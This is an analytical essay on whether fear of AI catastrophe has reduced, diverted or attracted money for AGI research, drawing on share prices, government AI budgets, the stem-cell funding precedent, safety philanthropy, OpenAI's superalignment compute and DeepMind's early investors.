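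Newsom had already expressed doubts about the bill, so share prices probably reflected a likely veto. Suppose investors thought a veto was 70% likely and the law would have reduced Meta's value by 1%. The remaining 30% chance of a 1% loss would have lowered the shares by only 0.3% before the veto, and the veto would then have raised them by about 0.3%. If Meta's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, nobody could distinguish such a small rise from chance. OpenAI and Anthropic, which the law would have affected more, had no publicly traded shares.

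The effect of the European Union's AI Act on investors is harder to test. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Investors learned about its contents gradually, and ChatGPT came out partway through. Much of the Act also concerns uses such as hiring and policing, so even a clear fall in share prices on one of those dates would not separate the effect of fear of AI catastrophe from that of ordinary consumer and civil-rights concerns.

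### From share prices to research

Lower share prices matter most to companies that depend on borrowing, such as CoreWeave, whose customers include OpenAI. On 5 November the yearly price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record 12.7% of the amount insured. That price implies roughly a one in five chance of default each year, under the common assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money. The true chance was probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk. Still, a company in that position can't borrow cheaply, and its customers may have to wait for computing power or pay more for it.

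The early evidence about construction is mixed. Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale. Microsoft had complained in October about late deliveries of data-centre capacity, so the tighter oversight may not have been a response to the election. IREN announced two new contracts on 6 November, and its shares rose 20%. On 1 December Xinhua mentioned reports that SpaceX planned to use fuel cells to power a data centre in Texas, where the next governor had promised to halt approvals. The industry's trade association promised to keep expanding when *Newsweek* approached it after the election, but did not directly address whether any companies were delaying projects.

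Frontier labs raised money in the same weeks. Anthropic completed its record flotation two weeks after the fall, despite warning in its prospectus of a political backlash. Alphabet and Amazon made their forecasts of higher spending in 2027 before the election. Their next quarterly results, due in early 2027, should show more clearly whether they have changed their plans.

Even if the leading AI labs build fewer data centres, their research may not shrink as much. Epoch AI estimated that the five leading American labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could outbid other users for available compute. They could also build abroad, or serve fewer customers and keep the chips for research. Each option costs money, and the labs with the least cash would have to cut research first.

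## Whether governments have withheld public money

Robert Atkinson predicted in 2015 that politicians would not want to fund a technology that might destroy the human race. Governments had already sharply cut funding for AI research several times by then, but they did so because the people paying for it had decided that it didn't work.

### The cuts of 1966 to the late 1980s

In 1964 the American military, the CIA and the National Science Foundation set up a committee called ALPAC to examine computer translation. Its 1966 report found no shortage of human translators. Hutchins (1996) goes through the reasoning in *ALPAC*. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The air force's computer system, whose output people had to correct, took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors took at least 65. Human translation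 was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, because readers needed longer to make sense of uncorrected computer translations. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

The ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. ALPAC said the agencies had spent $20 million on the subject in a decade, but Hutchins thinks only $12–13 million of that went to American translation research. Some funding had stopped before the report. Georgetown University's project received nothing after 1963 and Harvard's ended in 1964, while the University of Texas continued until 1975.

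Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more grant applications for AI research, so it asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) found some respectable work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but Lighthill was much less impressed by the robot-building meant to connect the two. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step has 100 possible two-step plans but ten billion ten-step plans, and a computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead.

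According to the overview in the online edition, the Lighthill report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. Scientists had written to Lighthill that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he had consulted the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about the need to keep such a machine under control. But Lighthill treated these predictions as wild exaggerations, like earlier ones that had failed, and not as a reason to be afraid.

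American military agencies became more selective about the research they funded in the 1970s. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required them to fund only research with a direct link to a military purpose, and in 1976 the defence research agency DARPA declined to renew a five-year programme on speech understanding. DARPA spent heavily on AI again from 1983 through its Strategic Computing Initiative. After 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of its computing office, cut the AI work because he thought the field had produced narrow successes without getting much closer to its broader goals.

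That programme did alarm some critics. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, warned in 1984 that it was dangerous to trust unreliable computers with decisions about weapons. But Schwartz was disappointed with AI rather than afraid of it, and a funder who thinks a machine will never work has little reason to fear what it will do.

### American AI budgets since 2015

A White House plan put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015. Later figures come from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, and cover fiscal years, which start the previous October. The 2020 figure is based on NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, and the 2021 and 2022 figures are based on the Computing Research Association's *NITRD Releases FY23 Supplement* (2022). The last three rows add figures from two sets of tables in NITRD's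 *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), one for research mainly about AI and one for the AI part of other computing research.

| Fiscal year | Federal AI research, $ billion | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 1.1 | Unclassified research, older definition |
| 2020 | 1.1 | Approved by Congress, civilian only |
| 2021 | 2.45 | Spending, including unclassified military research |
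| 2022 | 2.58 | Spending |
| 2023 | 3.21 | Spending |
| 2024 | 3.91 | Spending |
| 2025 | 4.19 | Estimate |
| 2026 | 2.82 | President's proposal |

Much of the jump between 2020 and 2021 comes from an accounting change. Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence Resources and Focus Areas* explains that the government then began counting all unclassified military programmes. From 2021 to 2025 the total grew by 71%.

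Congress passed the 2024 budget a year after the letter calling for a pause in AI training, and federal AI spending rose by 22% that year. An earlier NITRD table had shown a 5% drop, from $3.12 billion in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, excluding supplementary money in both years. The newer total for 2024 is almost a third higher. Agencies may have started to count more of their projects as AI, so real spending may have grown by less than 22%, but there is no sign of a fall.

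Little of this money pays for anything like AGI research. The National Institutes of Health account for 30% of the 2025 total, and their projects are medical. The Department of Agriculture has another $111 million. The closest match is the research mainly about AI at the NSF and DARPA, which came to $873 million in 2025, or about a fifth of the total, but this includes a lot of work on specialised systems. NITRD lists "perception, representation, learning, planning, and reasoning" among its priorities, and an AGI would need all of these. But it also says federal research is meant to complement industry's, so an agency may leave the most capable models to the frontier labs simply to avoid duplicating their work.

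The public budget for AI research is small compared with what those labs spend. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on research computing in 2025, more than twice what the federal government spent on all AI research.

### The cuts that Trump proposed

The budget proposal for 2026 would have cut federal funding for AI research by 33% in one year. Officials gave two reasons in the NITRD report: agencies usually spend more than the president requests in popular areas such as computing, and agencies were looking for savings and efficiency. The officials did not mention any danger from AI, and they described the remaining money as a way to achieve American "global dominance" in the field.

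The estimate for 2025 was 26% above that year's request. If 2026 spending exceeded the request by the same percentage, it would come to about $3.6 billion, still 15% below 2025. The first reason would then explain a little over half of the proposed fall, and the rest would be a real cut.

That cut was not aimed at AI, however. Federal computing research as a whole would also have fallen by 33%. Research mainly about AI would have lost 22%, and all other computing research 35%. The gap was widest at the NSF, where research mainly about AI would have lost 25% and the rest of its computing research 70%. If officials had feared AI, we would expect them to cut it more than research on networks or databases, but they proposed to cut it much less.

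Computing fared worse than research in general. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the president's request would reduce all federal research and development by 6%. But around half of that total is military, and much of that half pays for developing weapons, which the administration wanted to expand. The civilian science agencies faced much larger cuts. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported a proposed 55.8% cut to the NSF's whole budget, alongside a promise to keep AI and quantum research at the previous year's level. The later NITRD figures don't match that promise for AI, though the NSF planned to continue a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to advanced computing.

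Congress largely rejected the 2026 proposal, and the administration made a similar one for 2027. According to *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, the new proposal would cut the NSF's budget from about $8.75 billion to $4 billion. It would also affect bodies that are unlikely to build a superintelligence. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) lists cuts of 46.3% to NASA's science and 12.8% to the National Institutes of Health, and the abolition of the national endowments for the arts and the humanities.

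The comparison with quantum computing suggested earlier works better here because politicians see both fields as races with China. Scientific American reported that the 2027 proposal would cut the NSF's basic research by 32% in AI and by 37% in quantum science. The administration also planned to spend more on applied research in both fields at the defence and energy departments. If fear had played a large part, the proposed NSF cut should have been larger for AI than for quantum science, but it was slightly smaller.

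The NSF has also lost money without a vote. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the agency withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that the NSF's research account was the same size in 2024 and 2026, but that its six traditional research divisions had lost a combined 16%. The social sciences lost 40% and biology 27%, while the division for technology and business partnerships gained 46%. This suggests that the administration prefers commercial technology to basic research.

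By late 2026, officials had little reason to hide a fear of AI, though some may have done so. Given that autumn's polls, a politician who cut AI research could have presented the cut as a popular safety measure.

### Governments that sounded the alarm and kept paying

At a summit in England in November 2023, the United States, Britain, China, the European Union and more than twenty other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most advanced AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". If such fears lead governments to withhold money, their funding for AI research should have fallen in the following years.

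A week before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that people might lose control of AI completely. During the summit, his government tripled its planned spending on computers for AI researchers to £300 million, and three weeks later it promised another £500 million for computing. Britain doesn't publish a yearly total for government spending on AI research, but according to its 2021 national strategy, it had invested more than £2.3 billion of public money in AI since 2014.

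The next government did cut these plans. In August 2024 Labour ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects: £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and the extra £500 million. They said their predecessors had promised the money without setting any aside. They had just given much the same reason for cancelling a road tunnel near Stonehenge and a fund for reopening railway lines. The Edinburgh machine was meant for all kinds of science, including climate modelling and drug research, so it would have been an odd target for someone worried about AGI.

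Labour revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. The government that had talked most about catastrophe had first promised the money, which makes it hard to argue that fear held the funding back, even though official alarm had faded by the time of the revival.

The European Commission has steadily raised its spending on AI. It put about €1.1 billion into AI-related research from 2014 to 2017 (€275 million a year), then planned €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020 (€500 million a year). For 2021 to 2027 it planned around €1 billion a year, which covered both research and helping businesses use AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read out the one-sentence statement on extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament, and the Commission kept its spending plan. European funding for the Human Brain Project, one of the three largest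 projects in the 2017 survey of AGI research, ended that month because its ten-year programme was complete.

China is the hardest of the four to assess because it publishes no total for AI research. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that its government spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, a range too wide to use as a baseline. The finance ministry's overall science and technology budget rose by 10% in 2025, to 398 billion yuan. In April of that year, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks, and in the same speech he called for more effort on basic research and advanced chips.

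These governments paid for the technology and seem to have treated its dangers as something to manage with tests and rules. They may also have feared falling behind more than they feared the technology. Without the alarm, one of them might have started a huge public AGI project, which would not appear in a list of cuts. But nothing in the governments' own explanations for their cuts suggests this.

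### When alarm faded and came back

Governments became much less alarmed about AI risk in early 2025, which gives us a second test of whether alarm reduces public funding. At the Paris AI summit that February, US Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the same audience that the biggest risk could be missing out. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* said governments' desire to beat other countries had apparently replaced the concern about existential risk common a year before.

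If alarm had been holding back public money, funding should have risen once officials stopped worrying. Something like that happened in Europe, where von der Leyen used the summit to announce a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, most of it from private investors. But three months after Vance's speech, the US administration published a budget that would have cut federal AI research by a third. American spending had grown while officials were worried, and the president tried to cut it after they stopped. Wider arguments about the size of government mattered more than alarm did.

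Concern returned in 2026, from the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June to the warnings of September, but the budget process changed little. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that in July the White House pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in government-backed science, while its senior science adviser told lawmakers that overall research funding would fall in 2027. Using AI to study proteins or materials is not the same as building AGI, but a government frightened of AI would be unlikely to spend more on it while cutting research funding overall.

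The Senate released its funding proposals in November, two months after the warnings. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that they would give the NSF a modest increase, unlike the House's proposals, and that Congress has until 11 December to agree on funding. This is only weak evidence about the effect of the September warnings, because both chambers were working from a request the president sent in April. The 2028 budget request, due in February 2027, is the first that an alarmed administration could write from the beginning, and legislators may still become nervous in the way Atkinson describes.

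### Stem cells after 2001

Moral objections have restricted public funding for a science before. In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, which many Americans consider wrong. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay for research on embryonic stem cells only if they came from groups of cells, called lines, that already existed. States, companies and private donors could still fund research on newer lines.

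Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the policy reduced American stem cell research. They measured follow-up work by counting later papers that cited the most important stem cell papers from before the policy. For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, a genetic discovery of about the same age that the policy didn't affect. As in the comparison of AGI with quantum computing, the unaffected field shows roughly how the other would have grown. By that measure, American stem cell research fell 35–40% below the expected level.

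Most of the loss came between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at leading universities then found other money, and some Americans worked with colleagues in countries with looser rules. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, looked at the whole decade and found no significant overall effect. Americans contributed to 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share as for papers on RNA interference. American states had funded the research themselves, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. Publications grew quickly in the states that provided funding early and declined in those that never did.

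Both studies found an early setback followed by a recovery, and they differ mainly in what they counted and how many years they covered. The second may understate the loss, because an American laboratory had made the breakthrough and the United States might otherwise have produced more than its usual share of the papers. Both studies measured papers rather than money, so neither measures the size of the funding gap.

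Federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells rose after 2001. Bill Clinton's administration had invited applications but never awarded a grant, whereas the government spent about $24 million in 2005. The policy reduced funding only compared with what scientists had expected under Clinton's more generous guidelines, so yearly totals alone don't show how moral alarm affected the budget.

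The alarm over embryo research had this effect because it became a binding rule on grants. Many politicians had been uneasy about such research for decades, but the rule specified which cells the government would pay for. Scientists who also used newer cell lines had to do that work in a physically separate laboratory. National laws that went further had a larger and more lasting effect. Countries with tight restrictions, such as Germany and Italy, produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells, according to Vakili and colleagues.

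Opponents of stem cell research objected to how scientists did it, but governments can also impose binding funding rules when people fear what research might produce, as some do with AGI. In October 2014 the American government stopped new grants for certain experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous, because an accident might start a pandemic. The pause lasted three years.

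American agencies have no rule for AI like the 2001 policy on stem cells. Officials could write one, for example by refusing grants for training any model above a certain size, and it would be easier to enforce than a general instruction to be careful. It would affect AGI research less than the 2001 policy affected stem cell research, because universities depended on federal grants for much of their biology, while the frontier labs pay for their largest models with private money.

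## Whether money has moved from building AGI to making it safe

Atkinson predicted in 2015 that funding for controlling AI would survive the panic about AI, and that funding has since grown enormously. AGI research has lost money to safety only where the two competed for the same funds, which they usually did not.

Money or labour that goes to safety work counts as diverted only if, without the alarm, it would have gone to AGI research. As a formula:

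diverted = q × S

S is the safety funding that exists because of alarm about AI risk, and q is the share of S that would otherwise have gone to AGI research.

Suppose alarm raises yearly safety funding from £10 million to £100 million, so S is £90 million. Without the alarm, donors would have spent £55 million of that on global health, left £30 million invested and given £5 million to AGI projects. Then diversion is £5 million, and q, its share of S, is about 6%. You couldn't calculate q from the tenfold growth in safety funding alone.

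### How safety funding grew

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute received almost 300 proposals for research on keeping AI beneficial and chose 37 teams. The teams were to share about $7 million over three years, according to Tegmark (2015) in *And the winners are…*. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, named Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project as the donors. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* lists Open Philanthropy's share as $1,186,000, which leaves about $5.8 million from Musk. This is consistent with GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, which says the institute had planned to grant about $6 million of Musk's $10 million in this first round.

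Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By early 2025, its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* listed more than 310 grants worth over $450 million. An earlier analysis of 107 of them, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, found that annual funding was rising by about $9 million a year and projected $105 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports far more than that, with $157 million for technical safety research alone, up from $46 million in 2024.

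Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives broader totals, which also include security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing new people into the field). The funder committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. It also approved $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, more than twenty times the size of the 2015 programme.

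| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015–2018 | about $7 million | 37 research teams |
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | The same |
| British government | 2025 | £15 million | The Alignment Project |
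| British government | October 2026 | £120 million extra | AI Security Institute |

These are commitments, and the grantees may take years to spend them. For example, Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. Actual safety spending in 2026 is therefore probably growing more slowly than the table suggests.

Funding totals from different organisations also overlap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to FAR.AI, a research group, from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Adding FAR.AI's total to Coefficient's would count some of the same dollars twice.

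The British programmes are small by comparison. AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* describes the Alignment Project, a fund run by what is now the AI Security Institute, as offering grants of up to £1 million and computing credits from Amazon. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million for the institute itself, which tests the most powerful models before release.

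The largest gap in the record is what the frontier labs spend on safety. They employ many safety researchers but don't regularly publish what those teams cost, and they could well spend more than some of the philanthropists.

### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry, estimated in November 2025 that a small circle of donors had spent more than $1 billion. The donors included Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research as evidence that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 she raised her estimate to $2.879 billion.

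Weiss-Blatt (2026) is a critic of the people she is counting. In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, she calls them "a small set of extravagantly funded AI Doomers" and accuses them of authoritarian politics. Her total may still be correct, but she has a reason to overcount.

The new total combines money donors have already given with money they are projected to give. For example, Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 through 2026 come to about $1.5 billion, but two-thirds of that is for 2026, and part of that was still a forecast in October. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year, so its plans can change a lot within months.

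According to Fortune, she traces the money behind hundreds of groups back to their donors. This method leaves out the labs' own safety teams and includes groups that campaign for strict regulation or a moratorium, whose work is not safety research as defined here. Their campaigns might reduce AGI funding by making investors afraid of new laws, but that would be deterrence rather than a shift of money to safety research.

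Other critics give a much larger figure. The Bull Moose Project reports that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion, according to a *New York Post* article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* on the blog Pixel Envy. The *Post* article puts donations to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the total. Most of the rest may have nothing to do with AI, since Coefficient also funds vaccines, housing campaigns and farm animal welfare. Pixel Envy calls the *Post* article deceptive.

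Even the $2.879 billion is tiny next to what the industry spends. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta paid out $201.9 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*:

2.879 ÷ 201.9 = 1.4%

At that rate the four companies spend Weiss-Blatt's total in about 31 hours.

However, the two figures measure different things. Her figure covers years of past and future gifts, while the companies' covers three months. Donors mostly pay for people and projects, whereas capital expenditure buys buildings and chips that last for years and leaves out researchers' salaries. Much of that expenditure also has little to do with AGI, and the companies don't report AI data centres separately from others. So we can't conclude that the world spends 1.4% as much on safety as on AGI.

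Closer comparisons are possible with Coefficient's figures:

| Safety funding | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's total, $2.879 billion | Four companies' capital expenditure in one quarter, $201.9 billion | 1.4% |
| Coefficient Giving in 2026, about $1 billion | The same companies' capital expenditure in 2026, about $699 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third | 0.14% |
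| Coefficient Giving in 2025, $351 million | OpenAI's projected research computing in 2025, $9 billion | 3.9% |

The last row is the most informative because it compares a year of safety grants with a year of spending on something close to AGI research. If every dollar that Coefficient committed to safety in 2025 would otherwise have paid for OpenAI's research computing, OpenAI would have had about 4% more research computing. That is an upper bound, and the true effect must be much smaller, because q is far below 100% and OpenAI is only one lab.

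Safety grants could have diverted a larger share of AGI funding when the field was small. The 2015 grants came to about $2.3 million a year, and OpenAI spent about $30 million in 2017. If Musk and Open Philanthropy had given the grant money to OpenAI instead, its budget would have been about 8% larger.

### Where the money would otherwise have gone

Coefficient Giving says it has traditionally tried to divide its money so that one more dollar would do about as much good in any of its programmes, moving money whenever one looked better than another. AI safety therefore competed for money with work on vaccines, housing policy and chickens' living conditions, none of which builds AGI. The funder did give OpenAI a grant in 2017, but it did so to reduce the danger, and got a say in how the lab was run in return. Without concern about AI risk, Coefficient Giving, the largest safety donor, would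 have had little reason to fund AGI at all, so its q is probably close to zero.

The other causes don't seem to have suffered much either, as Coefficient was spending more on nearly everything. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced Coefficient's funding for programmes that save and improve lives in the same year that Coefficient's AI grants roughly tripled.

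Musk is a harder case because he was willing to pay for AGI research. He helped found OpenAI in December 2015, months after his safety grants went out. Perhaps he would have given OpenAI another $5.8 million if the safety programme hadn't existed. But he said he was backing OpenAI partly because he feared what others would build, so it is just as possible that without that fear he would have funded neither OpenAI nor the safety programme.

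Much of the next wave of safety money may come from wealth created by AGI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Only some of that would go to safety. When an employee sells Anthropic shares and donates the proceeds to a safety group, the money comes from whoever bought the shares, so the donation doesn't reduce Anthropic's funds. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI too. Safety funding and AGI funding would then rise and fall together even if some money were moving from one to the other, so comparing yearly totals would miss the shift.

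#### Public budgets

A government is more likely than a foundation to divert money from AGI research, because it often funds safety and capability research from the same budget. If a ministry has £100 million for AI and reserves £20 million for safety, other AI researchers have £20 million less to apply for. But if a tenth of the ministry's ordinary AI grants help to build AGI, AGI research loses only about £2 million, and the rest comes out of other work, such as crop monitoring and medical imaging. If the treasury gives the ministry an extra £20 million because the subject is safety, AGI research loses nothing.

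In 2023 the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on the safety of learning systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy. Some of the NSF's share may well have come from money for other AI grants. But the whole award was little more than 1% of what the NSF and DARPA spent in 2025 on research mainly about AI.

Britain offers the clearest public example of redirected funding. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build Britain's own capability in large AI models and encourage their safe use. As alarm about AI grew, ministers shifted the taskforce to studying the dangers of models built by others, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Some of the £100 million would probably have gone into British models otherwise, and alarm is the obvious reason it didn't. It is unclear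 how much, because the original plan also included helping public services use AI. Even the full sum would have been small for an attempt to catch up with OpenAI.

The evidence from the October 2026 package is less clear. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the £621 million in itemised spending went to four security programmes. That share overstates any shift towards safety because it includes £130 million for cyber defence and £165 million for biosecurity. The AI Security Institute's £120 million is 19% of the itemised total.

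EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) adds that the same package expanded the Sovereign AI Fund and paid for chip design. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents scaling up British AI firms and protecting the country as parts of one plan. If the Treasury fixed the total first, funding the institute left less for something else, though that could have been chip design rather than AGI research. If ministers agreed to a bigger package because voters were worried, that worry may have led to more money for both the institute and British AI firms.

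#### Inside the labs

A lab's computing power is the best place to look for diversion, because chips are scarce and a chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model at the same time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. The team's job was to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. If OpenAI had kept the promise, much of that computing power would have been diversion in the strict sense.

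OpenAI apparently didn't keep its promise. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything like the promised amount of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month, saying the team had been struggling for computing power, and OpenAI dissolved it. The promised amount would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If the total had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

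Spending on staff is harder to classify than spending on chips. If an engineer moves from training a model to testing it for dangerous abilities and the lab doesn't hire a replacement, money has clearly moved from AGI research to safety. But many safety researchers joined a lab only because it had a safety team, and might otherwise have stayed at a university. Coefficient now encourages people at frontier labs to leave and start safety projects. If they come from the labs' safety teams, they are doing the same kind of work for a different employer, and AGI research loses very little.

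Some new safety researchers come from outside AI development. Coefficient gave an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, most of whom would presumably have stayed in mathematics otherwise. The training programme MATS began with the idea of preparing software engineers for safety careers, and says that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Software engineers are more likely than mathematicians to have ended up building AI, so MATS is more likely to have drawn people away from that work.

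### Safety research that makes models better

Some people who worry about AI complain instead that money for safety speeds up AGI. Their main example is OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 method for training AI on people's judgements, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two of a model's outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. In the original experiments, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

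OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but no such training. ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, came out that November, and the investment boom followed. On this account, a few researchers' work on safety may have brought AGI research far more money than all the safety grants could have taken from it.

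Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's inventors, answered in a 2023 LessWrong essay that he thought the method had not been that important to progress, because simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, work nearly as well and the labs would have used them. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate what language models could do, and that progress would have been more abrupt when they found out. He added that researchers needed experience with RLHF before they could develop anything better for controlling more capable systems.

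Critics replied that ChatGPT's success had set off a race, so even a short delay would have been valuable. The disagreement is largely about how long the labs would have needed to make an equally appealing product without RLHF. OpenAI's 2022 results partly support each side. People preferred models trained only to imitate human-written answers to plain GPT-3, as Christiano's argument requires, but they liked the models trained with RLHF even more. I doubt that companies with so much to gain would have taken many years to close that gap.

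Other kinds of safety work can have the same effect, though a weaker one. A hospital may refuse to buy a model until someone has tested it for dangerous behaviour, so the tests help the lab to sell it. Suppose a lab moves $10 million from training to safety, and customers who now trust its model bring in an extra $15 million, which the lab spends on training. AGI research ends up with $5 million more than it would have had, even though the lab diverted $10 million from it.

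## Whether alarm has brought money into AGI research

Some of the people most afraid of AGI have funded efforts to build it. If alarm has brought in more money than it has kept out, its overall effect has been the opposite of what Atkinson and Huang feared. The money could have come from alarmed donors who wanted careful researchers to build AGI first, or from investors who weren't alarmed but thought the warnings made AI sound powerful. There is much better evidence about the donors than about the investors.

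### The argument for building it first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Anthropic now gives a similar reason for existing, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

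The danger of AGI research is a reason to fund it if a donor believes that AGI is coming whatever they do, that the outcome depends on who builds it, and that the new lab would be more careful than the old one.

It leaves out what a new lab does to the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading lab would build AGI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A more careful lab would run a 10% risk and has an even chance of finishing first, so funding it lowers the average risk to 15%. But if the competition makes both labs hurry, and this adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the benefit disappears:

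0.5 × (10% + 5%) + 0.5 × (20% + 5%) = 20%

If hurrying adds any more than that, the careful lab has made things worse. Several groups can also each believe they are the careful one, and the more of them act on that belief, the more likely AGI is to arrive whatever any one of them does. A lab that later needs billions from ordinary investors may also not stay as cautious as its first donors hoped.

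These objections are about whether the donors were wise. Money given on a bad argument still counts as attraction.

### DeepMind's first backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". According to *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference started by the Singularity Institute. There he introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and the main source of what Goertzel called the Scary Idea. Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, a technology investor who donated to the institute. Thiel invested roughly $2.25 million in DeepMind, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding*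 (2023).

Other investors had been less interested. In a conversation at Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis recalled telling the few venture capitalists in Britain that he planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and said they were "quite confused" (McDowell, 2026). DeepMind's entire funding at first was a couple of million dollars. The founders took no salary, and the money was running out while their program lost game after game of Pong by 21 to nil.

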